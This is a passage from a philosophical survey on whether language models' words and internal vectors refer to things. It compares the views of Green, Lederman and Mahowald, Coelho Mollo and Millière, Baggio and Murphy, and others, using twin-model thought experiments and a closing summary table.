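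Green's own argument relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*. To perform one is to utter words as words of a particular language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Someone who knows only which word is the noun and which is the verb can do this by saying "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "The dog barks". The words keep their Swahili meaning even though the speaker doesn't know it. Dust that settled in the shape of these words would contain no words, because grammar played no part in how it fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "every" and "if", which nobody could have introduced by pointing at a sample.

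But the twin models show that grammar can't be the whole answer. English and Twin English have the same grammar, so sensitivity to it doesn't determine which of them a model is using. Green has to say what does, and the obvious answer is that a model uses the language of the people who wrote its training text, which would make his account depend on history too.

### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much a model could do without beliefs, desires or intentions. They start with a page that falls out of a biography and blows into a broken photocopier, which copies it. Nobody intended the copy, but the word "Shakespeare" on it still refers to Shakespeare. They call this *derivative* reference because it depends on what the biographer wrote.

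Most of what a model writes is new, not copied from anyone's sentence. Lederman and Mahowald therefore compare it with a simpler program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word refers derivatively, but the string as a whole has no meaning. If it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is an accident, because the program chose each word independently of the others.

A program that replaces the name in that sentence with another name from its data might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think modern models do something similar on a larger scale. The models produce intelligible text because people wrote intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish. This dependence makes the words of a new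 sentence form a meaningful whole, and the explanation doesn't assume that the model has a mind.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to the revolutionary leader Robespierre, but presumably no one in the training data had used it for him. They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference:

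- *The people who gave feedback during training.* Models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough for their new names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *The people who built the model.* Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful text.
- *The user who wrote the prompt.* A random program might produce the same prompt by chance, and the name in the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
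- *The readers.* They would understand the same string equally well if the wind had written it in sand, where it would mean nothing.

They consider the last suggestion the most promising of the four, if someone can explain the difference between the model and the wind.

One could also say that the description determines who the name refers to, as it does for "Jack the Ripper" in Lewis's example. Phrases such as "Committee of Public Safety" already refer, and Koch allows that a model could introduce a name in this way. But the description doesn't clearly fit only one person. Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the committee and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and not Saint-Just, it must be because of something else, perhaps that the model would answer "Robespierre" if someone asked who she was.

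Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation of such behaviour is that the model *intends* the name to refer to Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a theory of mind associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. So anyone who thinks this theory might be true should take coined names as some evidence that models have intentions. People who reject the theory can say that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone. This would not affect whether the words that the model took from its training text refer to anything.

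### States selected for what they track

The arguments so far concern the words in a model's output. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) begin with the vectors inside the model and ask how these could be about anything in the world, independently of the meaning people read into them. This is Harnad's symbol grounding problem, restated for systems that calculate with vectors.

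They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them connect a representation to the senses and muscles, to other words, to what speakers have agreed on in conversation, or to a store of knowledge. Only the fifth, *referential grounding*, connects it to the thing it represents, and they argue that this is the one that matters. It has two conditions:

1. An internal state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain.
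2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

The second condition is meant to distinguish representation from mere correlation. It also makes error possible, because a state can have the function of carrying information about rain and sometimes fail to carry it.

Text meets the first condition indirectly, because the people who write it interact with the world. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, it preserves the internal states that help the model give them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track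 the position on the board, and changing those states changes the moves it predicts.

On this account, a model can represent the world without images or a body, and having them doesn't guarantee that it does. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected states for carrying information about the scene. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help if the model only translates instructions into commands and a separate system moves the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links what the system perceives to what it does and whether it succeeds. They add that a model's states might track features of the world that match no human concept. If so, the word "water" in its output could refer to water while the state that produced the word represented something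 else.

Lederman and Mahowald object to relying so heavily on fine-tuning, because models trained without human feedback also seem to write meaningful text. The argument from prediction might meet this objection, but Coelho Mollo and Millière defend that argument mainly for narrow domains such as board games.

Fine-tuning also raises a problem about where the meaning comes from, because people must interpret an answer before they can reward it for being accurate. Speakers of Languages 1 and 2 would reward the same answers, but one group would take them to be about Rome and the other about Oslo. If the models' states are about different cities as a result, the raters' interpretations are part of the reason, although the aim was to explain meaning without relying on interpreters. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters matter only as part of the model's history, and that after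 training the states keep their function whether or not anyone reads the output.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) places the source of grounding outside the model. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes their language, which shapes the training data and finally the model's numbers. Any reference in the model would then be derivative, as Lederman and Mahowald hold for most of the text it produces.

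### Do words refer, or do people?

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reject the idea of reference that Mandelkern and Linzen start from. As internalists, they explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. On their view, words are instructions the mind uses to build thoughts, and people, rather than words, refer to things.

They first argue that causal histories explain what very few words refer to. The history of "Peano" may lead back to a man, but that of "democracy" leads back to a concept. "Here" requires a speaker who is somewhere, and "us" requires one who has particular people in mind. They also observe that models process pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" isn't the kind of unit that has a history of use. This last point is weak because, as Lederman and Mahowald note about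 photocopiers, what the machine responds to at the lowest level doesn't matter as long as it reliably reproduces words.

Baggio and Murphy's main argument is that Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks. We treat them differently because we suspect that Luke meant something, but a fault in the phone might have produced the message. This shows only that a reader can't always tell a message from an accident. Similarly, a perfect forgery looks just like a real banknote but differs from it in its history.

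They do see a problem with denying reference altogether. If a model writes a biography of Peano, people need to be able to call some of its sentences false, and not just false on one reader's interpretation. They therefore suggest that, although the model cannot refer to anything, its text is *about* whatever it would be about if a person had written it. For the twin models, we would then have to ask whether that person lives on Earth or on Twin Earth. We can't tell from the text of the two biographies, so history seems to matter here as well.

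### Can conceptual role replace reference?

Piantadosi and Hill avoid the dispute because they treat reference as optional. On their view, a word's meaning comes largely from its *conceptual role*, the way its concept relates to other concepts. Water, for example, is what fills rivers, puts out fires and freezes in winter.

This account can't distinguish the twin models, because "water" has the same role in both, as does "a" in the models of Languages 1 and 2. If meaning were only role, a translator could render "a" as "Rome" in both languages, but that translation would be wrong for one of them.

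Piantadosi and Hill can accept that conceptual role is only part of meaning, and that the twins' words for water share that part but differ in another. The problem still arises for their example of the stamp, where only the stamp's job matters, because we describe that job with other words, such as "letter" and "pay". A relabelling can change what all these words apply to together while leaving every role the same. Conceptual role therefore explains much of what a speaker knows about stamps, but it connects the word "stamp" to actual stamps only if some of the related words already refer.

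### Does meaning need an intention?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further than Ostertag's doubts by denying that models' output has either reference or conceptual meaning. It argues that words have meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, and that models lack such intentions.

The photocopier is a good counterexample to a simple version of the first premise, because it has no intentions and the words on its copies are still meaningful. A defender can answer that whoever wrote the page had intentions, while nobody intended the new sentences a model writes. The question is then whether a new sentence needs an intention of its own. Lederman and Mahowald say it doesn't if the model reliably turns intelligible text into intelligible text. Green adds a distinction between what a speaker means and what the words mean. Someone who calls a wolfhound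 "a beautiful deerhound" may mean that dog, but the word "deerhound" keeps its usual meaning.

The second premise depends on how much an intention requires. Mandelkern and Linzen note that young children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities. At most, children have an implicit tendency to use words as others do, and it would be unfair to require more of a model. It is unclear whether a model has even this tendency. If interpretationism is true, the answer depends on how well attributing the tendency to the model explains its behaviour.

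Applied to the twin models, the positions give these results:

| Position | What the word needs | "Water" in the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | a place in a community whose use leads back to the liquid | H₂O and XYZ, if the models have such a place |
| Koch | training that keeps it in line with earlier use | H₂O and XYZ |
| Lederman and Mahowald | a suitable causal link to text that already refers | H₂O and XYZ |
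| Coelho Mollo and Millière | internal states selected for information about the liquid | H₂O and XYZ, if training selected such states |
| Piantadosi and Hill | the right relations to other concepts | same role, with reference a separate matter |
| Baggio and Murphy | a person who uses it to refer | no reference, though the text has a subject |
| *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* | an intention | no meaning |

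No test of the two models could show which row is right, because they behave identically whatever their words refer to. Research on a model's internal states could show whether it has the states that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, but not whether having them is enough for reference.
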